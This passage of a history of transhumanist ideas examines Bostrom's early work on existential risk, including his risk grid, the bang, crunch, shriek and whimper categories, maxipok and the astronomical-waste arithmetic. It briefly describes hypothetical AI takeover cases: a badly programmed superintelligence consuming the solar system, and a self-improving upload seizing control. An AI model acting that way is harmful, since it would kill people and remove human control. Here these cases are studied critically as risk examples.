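Yudkowsky also remembered his earlier views as more consistent than they were. Another member of the list had complained that he did not care what happened to humanity once it had created a superintelligence, and a defender said that he must have meant "human-ness" and not living people. Yudkowsky agreed with the defender. He added that ever since he first heard of the Singularity, he had believed that it involved no conflict of interest with humanity and that saving lives was one of its main purposes. But in 1998 he had explicitly accepted the painful death of the entire human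 race, and neither his 1996 letter nor his two posts of September 1998 mention the number of people dying each day. The complaint fairly described what he wrote in 1998, although his views had changed by 2001.

Bostrom changed his emphasis more than his opinions. In September 2001 he added a postscript to *What is Transhumanism?* on how his thinking had developed. In 1998 the main task had been to make people aware of what technology might do. Now he wanted to work out the details and take more account of "obstacles and downsides". Planning to minimise the risks of destructive technology, through accident or malice, had become "a central concern".

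He also conceded that the fear of transhumanism was partly legitimate, because people might lose some of the things they value most in pursuing technological improvements. They might build a utopia and forget to include those things. The future would then have gone badly wrong, even if nobody had died and no prohibition had held the technology back. The draft Principles of 1998 did not include this possibility.

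## 2001 to 2003: existential risk defined as the loss of a posthuman future

### From a talk in Palo Alto to a journal

Nick Bostrom first presented his theory of existential risk to people who already expected nanotechnology and superintelligent machines. The Foresight Institute held a gathering for its senior associates in Palo Alto, California, from 20 to 22 April 2001. The programme (Foresight Institute, 2001) includes two talks by Drexler on nanotechnology and evening meetings for people interested in the Singularity. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, spoke to one of the special interest groups. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a later notice of the talk, gives the subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong".

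Bostrom (2001) offered the Extropians list a written version of his paper in a post of 12 May, *Existential Risks*, and said he would present the paper again at Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin. In the abstract he named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of danger. Before publication, he added nuclear holocaust as an example of a familiar threat. Lost potential was part of the idea from the beginning, since the May abstract included threats that could "ruin the potential of human civilization for all time to come".

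The final version, Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002), came out on 1 March 2002 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He and Pearce had founded the journal in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and the World Transhumanist Association published it. The journal is now called the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, and its *Journal History* dates the first change of title to November 2004. But in *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2001), a post to the Extropians list on 19 July, editor-in-chief Walker announced that the journal had already changed its name.

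Bostrom and Hanson had also edited the journal, according to the editorial *Celebrating our past, imagining our future*. The contents list of the Journal of Evolution and Technology includes earlier articles by Moravec on when computers would match the human brain and by Sandberg on daily life among "Jupiter brains", and a survey of attitudes to cryonics. Bostrom's referees probably found his paper's assumptions familiar. The journal's stated purpose was to cover subjects that mainstream journals avoided as too speculative or interdisciplinary, so he might have had trouble publishing the paper elsewhere.

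Bostrom also consulted people outside the movement. In his acknowledgments, he thanks thirteen people by name for comments. Some were close to the Extropians list or the Foresight Institute, such as Hanson, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute. But John Leslie also commented, and Bostrom had discussed the subject with six others, including Joy, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and Keith DeRose, who taught philosophy at Yale.

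Bostrom's footnotes are better evidence of influence than his acknowledgments, which prove only that he talked to someone. He referred readers to the first two chapters of Leslie's "excellent book" for several of the sudden disasters, and to Joy's essay for the recent controversy. He relied on Drexler and Freitas for the dangers of nanotechnology, and on Yudkowsky for those of badly designed AI. He thus took his examples of dangers from both transhumanists and non-transhumanists, but his way of sorting them owed much more to transhumanism.

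Transhumanists adopted the paper quickly. In February 2002, members of the Extropians list were discussing the ten most likely ways for the world to end. Atkins (2002) recommended Bostrom's paper in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end* as "one of the more definitive works in this area".

### The grid and the definition

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, began by sorting risks according to their scope, meaning how many people they affect, and their intensity, meaning how badly they affect each person. His grid has six categories:

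| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Probability is a third dimension and applies to every category. A risk deserves more attention if it is likely and if people can change its likelihood.

Bostrom counts some horrific disasters as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them. His examples include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. For the same reason, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster, although it might be terminal for the cities under attack.

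Bostrom counts permanent brain damage and a life sentence in prison as terminal disasters, as well as death, because they radically reduce people's potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". The comparison with prison allows him to treat humanity's survival in a permanently reduced condition as similar to its extinction.

He then defined an existential risk as one that could either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later writers quote this wording, although Bostrom revised it in 2013. The definition no longer refers to anyone's aspirations. A prisoner's loss is easy to see because he wants to leave and can't. But if people were content to remain human, a permanent barrier to becoming posthuman would curtail their potential without frustrating any of their aspirations. The comparison with prison therefore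 doesn't justify counting that barrier as a terminal disaster, and Bostrom would need a separate argument that unused potential is a loss even to people who don't want to use it.

Like the draft Principles of 1998, the definition refers to intelligent life in general, which could include machines. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction. His example is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. But if this machine survives and counts as intelligent life, Earth-originating intelligent life has not died out, and the disaster must lie in the loss of potential. Someone who thinks only about human survival can see what has gone wrong without considering lost potential.

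Bostrom measured risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first existential risk that humans created, because the people who carried it out could not be certain. This is a reasonable definition of risk for someone who has to make a decision, and it means that a better calculation can eliminate an existential risk.

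He gave several reasons for treating these risks as a special category. People usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Reducing the risk benefits everyone, whether or not they contribute, so markets and individual countries will probably do too little. If future generations also matter, the harm is even larger, though how much larger depends on how heavily one discounts future benefits.

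### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, taking "bang" and "whimper" from the last lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men".

A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth-originating intelligent life dies out. Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang, including a catch-all for the unforeseen, and ranked them roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, offering the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, because destructive replicators seemed considerably easier to build than a defence against them. Nuclear war came second, followed by the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and somebody will turn it off. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and engineered disease fifth, while asteroids came next to last.

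In a crunch, human life continues in some form but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. A religious or ecological movement might take over the world, for example, and use surveillance or mind control to make its government impossible to overthrow. A crunch could also follow the collapse of civilisation, if earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that survivors would need to rebuild. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs. He also discussed "dysgenic" pressures as a possible cause, but dismissed them as too slow to matter.

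In a shriek, some form of posthumanity does arise, but it is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Suppose that engineers upload one person before anyone has built a human-level AI. The upload could run faster and redesign its own mind, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. If this happened quickly, the uploaded person might become vastly more intelligent than everyone else, seize control and prevent others from uploading. The whole future would then be shaped by one person's selfish preferences.

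A whimper begins well. A posthuman civilisation arises, but evolves in a direction that gradually and irreversibly eliminates the things we value, or leaves only a tiny fraction of them. Bostrom explained in an appendix how this might happen:

- Uploads and machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so they evolve much faster than biological humans.
- Some of them spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning activities that they value but that bring no economic return. Others spend everything on growth.
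- The second group grows faster. Unless somebody enforces property rights almost perfectly across cosmic distances, the hobbyists eventually disappear. The survivors may not even be conscious.
- A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then lose out to societies that did not.
- The only way to protect them everywhere may therefore be a "singleton", a single independent authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

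Bostrom warned that this was a suggestive story and not a proof. The remedy it implies is awkward because a stable world government is also one of his main causes of crunches and shrieks. An authority strong enough to prevent a whimper could also cause a crunch or a shriek if it had the wrong values.

### A comfortable future that counts as a disaster

Bostrom defines bangs simply as extinction, but he defines the other three kinds of existential risk by what happens to posthumanity. In a crunch people never reach it, in a shriek they reach a poor version of it, and in a whimper they reach it but it goes wrong.

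One of the crunches is "technological arrest", in which the move to a posthuman world proves too difficult for people ever to achieve. Sagan had wanted to prevent a nuclear war from cutting off ten million years of ordinary human lives. Under Bostrom's classification, those same years would be an existential disaster if everyone remained human, however happy they were.

Bostrom accepted this and concluded that we should not blame technology for imposing existential risks, because without it our chances of avoiding an existential disaster would be "nil". This follows from his classification alone, however dangerous the world is for people without advanced tools. A society that never develops the necessary technology never becomes posthuman, and so has already suffered a crunch. People who see nothing terrible in remaining human have no reason to be moved by the argument, though they might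 still want technology for other reasons, such as deflecting asteroids.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to existential risk defines it by the loss of very large amounts of value, on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not hold. This criticism fits Bostrom's four classes better than it fits his definition, which mentions "potential" without saying what that potential is. Parfit, who cared about the future of the sciences, the arts and moral progress, could have used the same definition and meant something quite different. But the classes Bostrom used to explain it in 2002 leave much less room for interpretation.

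Several of Bostrom's examples, such as the permanent collapse of civilisation or permanent rule by a tyrant, would alarm almost anyone, whether or not they wanted to become posthuman. But these examples combine two kinds of harm. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom, 2006), published in the World Economic Forum's *Global Agenda*, describes a totalitarian world government that oppresses its citizens and also bans technology for enhancing human capacities, "depriving humanity of its potential". If the government did not oppress its citizens and they liked it, only the ban would be left. Transhumanists would still see a disaster of the same general kind as extinction, while many other people would see at most a mistaken policy.

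Whether an outcome is a shriek depends on what is "desirable" in a posthuman world, and Bostrom noted that one might think it very desirable for the people alive today to be there to enjoy it. On that interpretation, even a smooth and completely successful transition would be a "major existential risk" if it took place eighty years from now, because almost all of them would be dead by then unless cryonics or longer lives saved them. In a footnote he added that the 150,000 deaths a day could then be part of an existential disaster already under way.

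At that rate, about 4.4 billion people would die in the eighty years. Yudkowsky and More had already treated such deaths as a reason to hurry. Bostrom wrote that the "if" in this argument contained a profound problem about value, which he would not try to resolve there. But the problem affects his whole subject, because delaying dangerous technologies would reduce existential risk on one interpretation and bring about an existential disaster on the other.

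### The 25% estimate

Bostrom described two ways of estimating "our chances of creating a posthuman world". The direct way is to give each possible disaster a probability and subtract the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

This works if each p is the probability that a particular disaster is the one that ends our prospects. Bostrom ranked the disasters within each class but gave no probability for any of them, so the total cannot be calculated from his ranking.

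The indirect way is to look for general features of the world that limit how optimistic we can be. Bostrom gave the fullest explanation of Hanson's idea of the Great Filter. We see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, despite the great many planets, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is behind us, perhaps the origin of life itself, then we have already been lucky. If it is ahead of us, then almost every civilisation that reaches our level fails soon afterwards. Bostrom thought that what biologists knew was consistent with the step being behind us, so the argument showed little about our prospects. Discovering life that arose independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would make the early steps look easier.

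His other indirect arguments were no more precise. He rejected the application of Leslie's doomsday argument to our situation. His own simulation argument implied that people who don't believe they live in a simulation should expect either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman or that almost no posthuman civilisation runs large numbers of simulations of its ancestors. He also warned against taking comfort from humanity's long survival, because even if most planets like ours suffered a sterilising disaster, the only observers would be on the planets that had escaped.

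Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. None of his arguments leads to this number. He also did not say what period it covers, though a 25% risk over the next century is much more urgent than the same risk over the next million years. The figure includes crunches, shrieks and whimpers, so it is not an estimate of the probability of extinction alone.

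In 2006 Bostrom admitted that such estimates involve "a large helping of subjective judgment", and that people who think the risk is high may be more likely to publish books about it. He compared his figure with Leslie's 30% for extinction within five hundred years and with Martin Rees's view that our present civilisation has no better than an even chance of surviving the century. These figures are about different events and periods, so they support one another less than they seem to. Leslie and Bostrom had also read each other's work, so their estimates were not independent.

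The estimate is weak, but Bostrom's case for taking existential risk seriously doesn't depend much on it. He thought the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were 1%, because the possible loss was so large, which is an argument from expected value. But a 1% risk and a 25% risk can justify very different policies. Somebody deciding whether to delay a lifesaving technology by ten years needs to know which is closer to the truth.

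### Differential technological development

Bostrom agreed with More that a complete ban on a profitable technology would fail, and with Joy that some technologies could destroy everything if a ban failed just once. He concluded that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive. This strategy, differential technological development, means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, researchers should develop vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective equipment as early as possible, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Defences against nanotechnological weapons should be in place before many independent powers have the weapons. Drexler's argument for the active shield had already depended on the same sequence.

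The obvious objection is that nobody can tell the two kinds of technology apart. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 argument that any attempt to divide a technology into useful and harmful subjects would break down "in a decade". Bostrom's own paper gives the example of Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice as pests. They accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every infected mouse and half of those they had vaccinated, and they published the work openly.

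Von Neumann's objection is more damaging to Joy's relinquishment, which requires separating dangerous technology from useful technology permanently, than to Bostrom's proposal, which requires separating them only temporarily. A lead of ten years might be long enough to develop a vaccine. But the mousepox case suggests that researchers may not know whether their work is dangerous until they have finished it, when it is too late to follow Bostrom's advice.

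Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", even though he thought it might kill everyone. He did not want to slow technology in general or AI in particular. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that a superintelligence that turned out well could help with all the other dangers. It could quickly design defences against nanotechnological weapons, for example, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making it easier to reach through uploading.

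Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to check. Let s be the probability that superintelligence causes a disaster, n the probability that nanotechnology does so if it comes first, and m the lower probability if a superintelligence is already there to help. The chance of surviving both is:

- (1 − s)(1 − m) if superintelligence comes first
- (1 − n)(1 − s) if nanotechnology comes first

With s and n both at 20% and m at 5%, humanity has a 76% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if superintelligence comes first and 64% if it comes second. This assumes that s is the same in both cases. If people used the extra years to work on safety and reduced s to 5%, the chance would also be 76% with superintelligence second, and any further reduction would make it better to wait. Bostrom did not discuss this possibility when he recommended an early superintelligence. He did cite Yudkowsky's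 work on how to make AI friendly, which suggests he knew preparation might matter.

Later writers have used the same principle, differential technological development, to reach the opposite conclusion. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) proposes delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, though not for centuries, while researchers work on AI safety and protection against engineered diseases. It argues that delaying AI by another year might be worthwhile even if nobody could delay the other two, because AI is probably the most dangerous of the three. Both conclusions are consistent with the principle, because applying it depends on estimates of how dangerous each technology is and how much people can learn by waiting.

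Bostrom also wanted people to pursue information technology, intelligence enhancement and surveillance "as vigorously as possible". Surveillance would make it easier to enforce rules against dangerous technologies. Yet he had named advanced surveillance as a tool that a bad world government might use to make itself permanent. He recognised that dictators could misuse it and hoped for a two-way system in which citizens could also watch the authorities, though this would depend on the authorities agreeing to it.

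### Force as a last resort

Bostrom was prepared to stop a technology by force in one situation. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has built Drexler's assembler, dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences against them, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Most countries agree to strict limits and monitoring until the defences are ready, but a few refuse. Bostrom thought the others should first try persuasion and pressure, and then use force or the threat of force if these fail.

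Bostrom called this "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He thought the attack should go no further than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the country's people afterwards. But the other countries would not have to wait for violence, because he thought a decision to develop the technology without enough regulation would already be an act of aggression, and more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. Democracies would hesitate to act before they had seen a disaster, so he wanted the public to accept the moral argument in advance.

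Bostrom wrote this before the attacks of 11 September 2001, as he says in a footnote on defence spending. The argument is persuasive if one accepts everything in the example. But a real government would have to guess whether the danger existed, and Bostrom's account of risk puts few limits on that guess. He counts the first atomic test as an existential risk even though it could not have ignited the atmosphere. By that standard, a government that attacked because of a similar mistake about nanotechnology could honestly claim to be preventing an existential disaster. The example also assumes that force would work, which is doubtful for a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories.

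His other proposals were much less dramatic. He wanted more research, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. He also recommended better tracking of asteroids, a public watchdog to review risky physics experiments, and stronger defences against epidemics. A person could support all of these without having a view on whether humanity should become posthuman.

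### Maxipok

At the end of the paper, Bostrom offered a rule of thumb for people who want to act for the good of humanity as a whole. The rule, which he named maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any future without an existential disaster. He thought this aim should usually dominate because the loss from a disaster would be so enormous. He added that the rule was not absolute, since there are clearly other moral aims.

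A follower of maxipok tries to improve the odds of an okay outcome, while a follower of maximin chooses the action with the best worst case. The worst case always includes extinction, because a cosmic accident could destroy us at any moment whatever we do. Bostrom pointed out that under maximin people should therefore throw a party, since that is the best thing to do if everyone is about to die.

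Maxipok can favour a policy that makes extinction more likely, so following it differs from maximising the chance of survival. Suppose a permanent worldwide ban on AI, nanotechnology and human enhancement would give humanity a 99% chance of living on comfortably for millions of years, while developing the technologies carefully would give it a 75% chance of a good posthuman future and a 25% chance of extinction. Someone whose main aim was to prevent extinction would choose the ban. On Bostrom's classification, however, the ban leads to a crunch, so its probability of an okay outcome is zero, and maxipok favours development. Maxipok would recommend even a long temporary ban, provided that it improved the final odds and that the delay did not itself count as a disaster.

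Maxipok also ignores differences between okay outcomes. If one policy gives a 90% chance of a future worth 100, and another gives a 91% chance of a future worth 50, their expected values are 90 and 45.5, but maxipok still selects the second. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) makes the related objection that the rule implicitly assumes most possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. If many fall in between, people might do more good by influencing which values and institutions become permanent, even when this has no effect on existential risk.

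Bostrom could reply that shrieks and whimpers already include futures that lose most of their potential value, so an okay outcome cannot be very bad. Those categories would include a future that achieves 1% of what was possible, but probably not one that achieves half. A rule of thumb can still be useful if it has some exceptions, but how many are acceptable depends on how often people face a choice like the one between those two policies.

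### "Transhumanist Values"

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) explains how existential risk fits into the transhumanist project. He had been working on the essay at the same time as *Existential Risks*, which cites it as a 2001 manuscript. He describes the core value of transhumanism as the opportunity to explore the posthuman realm, and argues that the thoughts, feelings and ways of life open to human beings are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Just as chimpanzees cannot understand human philosophy or ambitions, we may be unable to imagine some of the best things that posthumans could have.

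He came nearest at the time to explaining why people with no wish to become posthuman should regret losing the chance when he borrowed a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. You might therefore already value some form of posthuman life without knowing it. This gives people a reason to keep the possibility open, but it shows only that they *may* be missing something. A loss of unknown size is a weak reason for putting a comfortable human future in the same category as extinction.

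Bostrom also insisted that individuals should be free to refuse enhancement, and recognised that some people would prefer to stay as they are. It would be strange if everyone could rightly refuse and the result were an existential disaster. Sidgwick had said something similar about celibacy, which is harmless if a few people choose it but ruinous if everyone does. The freedom to refuse is compatible with Bostrom's definition of existential risk if later generations remain free to choose differently, because a crunch has to be permanent.

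The essay lists global security as one of three conditions for the transhumanist project, and Bostrom called it the project's "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement". He repeated his definition of existential risk and said that humanity must avoid such a catastrophe "at any cost". He reasoned that nobody will explore the posthuman realm if humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential to develop. In this passage he valued safety as a means to the transhumanist goal and did not mention the billions of people whom extinction would kill.

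The remaining conditions are technological progress and wide access. Wide access means that everybody, including people alive now, should ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman. To show why, Bostrom imagined painlessly killing all six billion people on Earth and replacing them with six billion similar ones. He argued that this would be a terrible wrong even though the new population would be as large and happy as the old one, because "human beings are not disposable". Likewise, it would not be enough for new posthumans to exist after the present population had died.

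He wrote that wide access was, "other things being equal", an argument for "moving forward as quickly as possible", because 150,000 people were dying every day before they could use the technology. He hoped it would arrive within his readers' lifetimes.

Other things are seldom equal, because a faster programme usually leaves less time for tests and defences, which adds some risk. If security is nonnegotiable, the daily deaths can never justify haste that makes a disaster even slightly more likely. But elsewhere in the essay Bostrom wrote only that the project should avoid "unacceptable" existential risks, which suggests that some are acceptable. He did not say how many lives would have to be at stake to make a risk acceptable.

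Whether delay is justified depends on whose lives count. If only people already alive matter, each year of delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, as in Yudkowsky's case for haste. If people who might live in the distant future also matter, a far smaller reduction could justify the delay. In 2002 Bostrom had left open whose lives count, and until he answered that question he could not say whether transhumanists should hurry or wait.

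## 2003 to 2004: the astronomical-waste argument for safety over speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that the choice between safety and speed depends on whose lives count. People who want the greatest total well-being should put safety ahead of speed by an enormous margin, while people who care only about those already alive have a serious reason to hurry. Bostrom started from a calculation that the astronomer Milan Ćirković had published the year before in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. The paper appeared in *Utilitas*, a journal of utilitarian philosophy, so Bostrom was now writing for moral philosophers as well as transhumanists.

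### Ćirković's estimate

Ćirković, who worked at the observatory in Belgrade, asked how much humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. His article appeared in the same transhumanist journal as Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, and he thanked Bostrom for discussing it with him.

He introduced the problem with a story about an imaginary civilisation whose astronomers believe their universe will supply usable energy for ever, so nobody feels any urgency about spreading into space. Then better observations show that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Remote galaxies are passing permanently out of reach, and life cannot continue indefinitely, although it can last a very long time if the civilisation starts expanding into space early enough. Astronomers on Earth had recently made much the same discovery by observing exploding stars.

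Ćirković then estimated what a century's delay would cost:

- The Local Supercluster, the vast group of galaxies that contains our own, gives out about 10¹² times as much light as the Sun, and almost all of it escapes unused.
- Physics sets a minimum energy cost for processing one bit of information, and the cost is lower in colder surroundings. At the temperature of deep space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, a century of that starlight would pay for 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits.
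- He assumed that a future civilisation could use a tenth of this, or 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits.
- He took the complexity of a human being to be 10²³ bits, a figure from the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dividing by it gives 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes lost for each century of delay.

Ćirković's calculation divides by a person's complexity, which is doubtful because living for decades takes much more processing than describing a person once. A brain that performs 10¹⁷ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²⁶ in a century. If each operation used up one bit, the same starlight would support about 10⁴³ lives, a few thousand times fewer than Ćirković thought.

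He called his figure an absolute lower limit, partly because it left out existential risks. He thought these made delay even more harmful, since a civilisation that has not spread through space is easier to destroy, and delay keeps it vulnerable for longer. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of the article, Ćirković included the risk in his formula but made it depend only on time. The formula therefore cannot account for the possibility that hurrying makes a disaster more likely, which is the basis of Bostrom's argument.

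The longer version also states an assumption that the original covered only briefly. Ćirković conjectured that an intelligent community tends to maximise its total number of observer-moments, meaning short stretches of one observer's experience. He admitted this was highly uncertain. Even if true, the conjecture only predicts how civilisations will behave, and they might be wrong to behave that way. Bostrom needed a moral premise instead, and took one from utilitarianism.

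### Bostrom's lower bound

Bostrom wanted a figure that a sceptic would find harder to reject. He objected that Ćirković's estimate assumed a civilisation could put all the lost energy to productive use, which no known technology could come close to doing. This is slightly unfair, because Ćirković had assumed only a tenth, but even a tenth of the physical maximum is a very optimistic basis for a lower bound. Bostrom therefore counted stars, and gave each one a computer of a kind that somebody had at least outlined in print:

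- The Virgo Supercluster, another name for the Local Supercluster, contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could draw enough power from one star to perform 10⁴² operations a second. All the stars together could support 10⁵⁵.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer. Bostrom thought that simulating enough of a person's surroundings to make the experience convincing would not add much.
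- Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives.

A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a computer can be conscious, Bostrom offered a second estimate that counted only biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

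| Estimate | Who would be living | Lives lost per century | Lives lost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ćirković | Minds run near the physical limits of computing | 5 × 10⁴⁶ | about 10³⁷ |
| Bostrom, digital | Simulated humans | 10³⁸ | about 10²⁹ |
| Bostrom, biological | Humans with ordinary bodies | 10²³ | over 10¹³ |

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a later reply to a critic of space settlement, still puts the loss nearer 10⁴⁶ than 10³⁸. Bostrom did not think the choice of number mattered, since all of them are huge. All of them, including Bostrom's "lower bound", are also estimates of how many people could live. The number who would live might be far smaller, because a civilisation that could support 10³⁸ people might prefer to have fewer, or might leave most of the stars alone. Ćirković recognised this when he wrote that the actual number would depend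 on social factors he could not study.

### From speed to safety

If each second of delay means ten trillion fewer lives, then bringing the settlement of space forward by one second does more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom wrote that "we appear to have a utilitarian argument for the greatest possible urgency", but then pointed out that this argument ignores the chance of never settling space at all.

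The comparison takes only a little algebra. Suppose that a flourishing civilisation would last T years and that each of those years is equally valuable. If humanity has a probability P of getting that far, the expected value of the future is P × T, counted in years of flourishing. Now suppose that people delay by d years, and use the time to raise the probability by r. The expected value becomes (P + r)(T − d), which is an improvement as long as:

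d < rT / (P + r)

Since the probability P + r can't exceed 1, the longest worthwhile delay is at least r × T. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is just one billion years and r is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is at least ten million years, the figure Bostrom gave. If humanity's chances were initially 75%, it would be about thirteen million.

Realistic delays to technology last years or decades, nowhere near ten million years, so the loss they cause is tiny compared with the effect of even a small change in the probability of success. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". He proposed that utilitarians replace their rule of maximising expected total well-being with a simpler one, "Minimize existential risk!"

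The number of lives lost per second does not appear in the formula because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally, so it cancels. The answer would be the same for 10²⁹ lives a second as for one. The number of lives matters when utilitarians compare existential risk with other causes. On the biological estimate, a billion years of settled space contain 10³⁰ lives, and cutting the risk of losing them by one part in a billion is worth 10²¹ lives in expectation. No programme for people alive when Bostrom wrote could save that many lives, since there were only six billion of them.

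*Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum discussion site, also argues for safety over speed, using the age of the universe. The universe has existed for around ten billion years, so we would not expect it to lose more than about one ten-billionth of its potential in a year, or a billionth in a decade. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade is an expected loss of a thousandth of that potential, which is a million times as much. *To reduce astronomical waste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a species planning to colonise the universe should do its research, take a break and then travel very fast.

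The entry also notes that "astronomical waste" has changed meaning. Bostrom used the phrase for the value lost by settling space late. Later writers usually mean the value lost by never settling it, for instance because an asteroid has killed everyone. Bostrom said this second loss mattered more than the loss from delay. A reader who first meets the phrase in a later work may not realise that his paper was about timing.

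Bostrom's conclusion favours safety, which does not always mean going slowly. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* mentions a traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a one in a hundred million chance of wiping out humanity in any year. If settling space would end that danger, then a year's delay loses about ten times as much through the added exposure to asteroids as through wasted starlight. Ćirković was therefore right that waiting can be dangerous. Anyone applying Bostrom's rule has to add up the risks of acting and of waiting, and should want a technology sooner if that lowers the total. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, which Bostrom had proposed the year before.

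### What the comparison assumes

The argument depends on the total utilitarian premise that additional happy lives make an outcome better. Bostrom also assumed that these lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation capable of interstellar travel could probably provide at least tolerable conditions.

The argument also requires well-being to add up across people, so that one person's happiness does not count for less because many others are happy too. Someone who also values friendship, noble character or artistic appreciation can still accept Bostrom's conclusion. He allowed that some goods, such as the diversity of a population, might grow more slowly as more people are born. The conclusion holds if a substantial part of what matters continues to add up.

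Bostrom was less careful about discounting, which means giving future benefits less weight because they are in the future. He wrote that some discounting would not change his conclusion. The waste would still be enormous under a modest discount, because an enormous number of lives would remain, but the comparison between speed and safety would change greatly. If benefits lose 1% of their weight each year, delaying the whole future by one year loses about 1% of its value. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about one year, compared with ten million years without discounting. Many economists use higher rates. Utilitarians usually reject any discount on well-being itself, though Bostrom noted that they might have difficulty doing so consistently if their actions could affect an infinite number of people.

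The formula also treats value as roughly proportional to time, so a late start loses only the missed years. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes the related point that the value of changing existential risk can grow in proportion to humanity's whole potential. Delay would lose much more if there were a deadline. For example, if another civilisation were about to take half the galaxies within reach, arriving a century late might lose half the future. Bostrom partly avoided this problem by considering only our own supercluster. The larger the region, he wrote, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled it before we arrive.

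### If only people already alive count

Bostrom then asked what follows from a person-affecting view. On this view, almost no future people count because, as Parfit had pointed out, anything that greatly affects the future also changes who will exist. Bostrom made an exception for embryos and fetuses. Everyone else who counted was already alive, about six billion people in 2003.

If none of the roughly six billion people then alive would live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, each would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. Bostrom thought the total, 240 billion years, was a terrible loss but comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that reducing existential risk would then be "very important but not completely dominating", so a philanthropist who was better at fighting malaria might reasonably choose to do that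 instead.

But some people now alive might live much longer than that. A Singularity might come within their lifetimes, or nanotechnology might give doctors enough control over the body's chemistry to reverse ageing. Bostrom argued that even people who distrust the futurists predicting this should give it at least a 1% chance, because technological forecasts are so often wrong that nobody can be confident it won't happen. That is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it doesn't justify choosing 1% in particular.

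Bostrom also had to show that astronomical resources would do these people much good. He argued that they might, even though Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. Future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and longer lives, and it is not clear that the benefits of having more of these would level off. Bostrom had in mind lives of "perhaps billions of subjective years". A 1% chance of living one billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years a person otherwise stands to lose.

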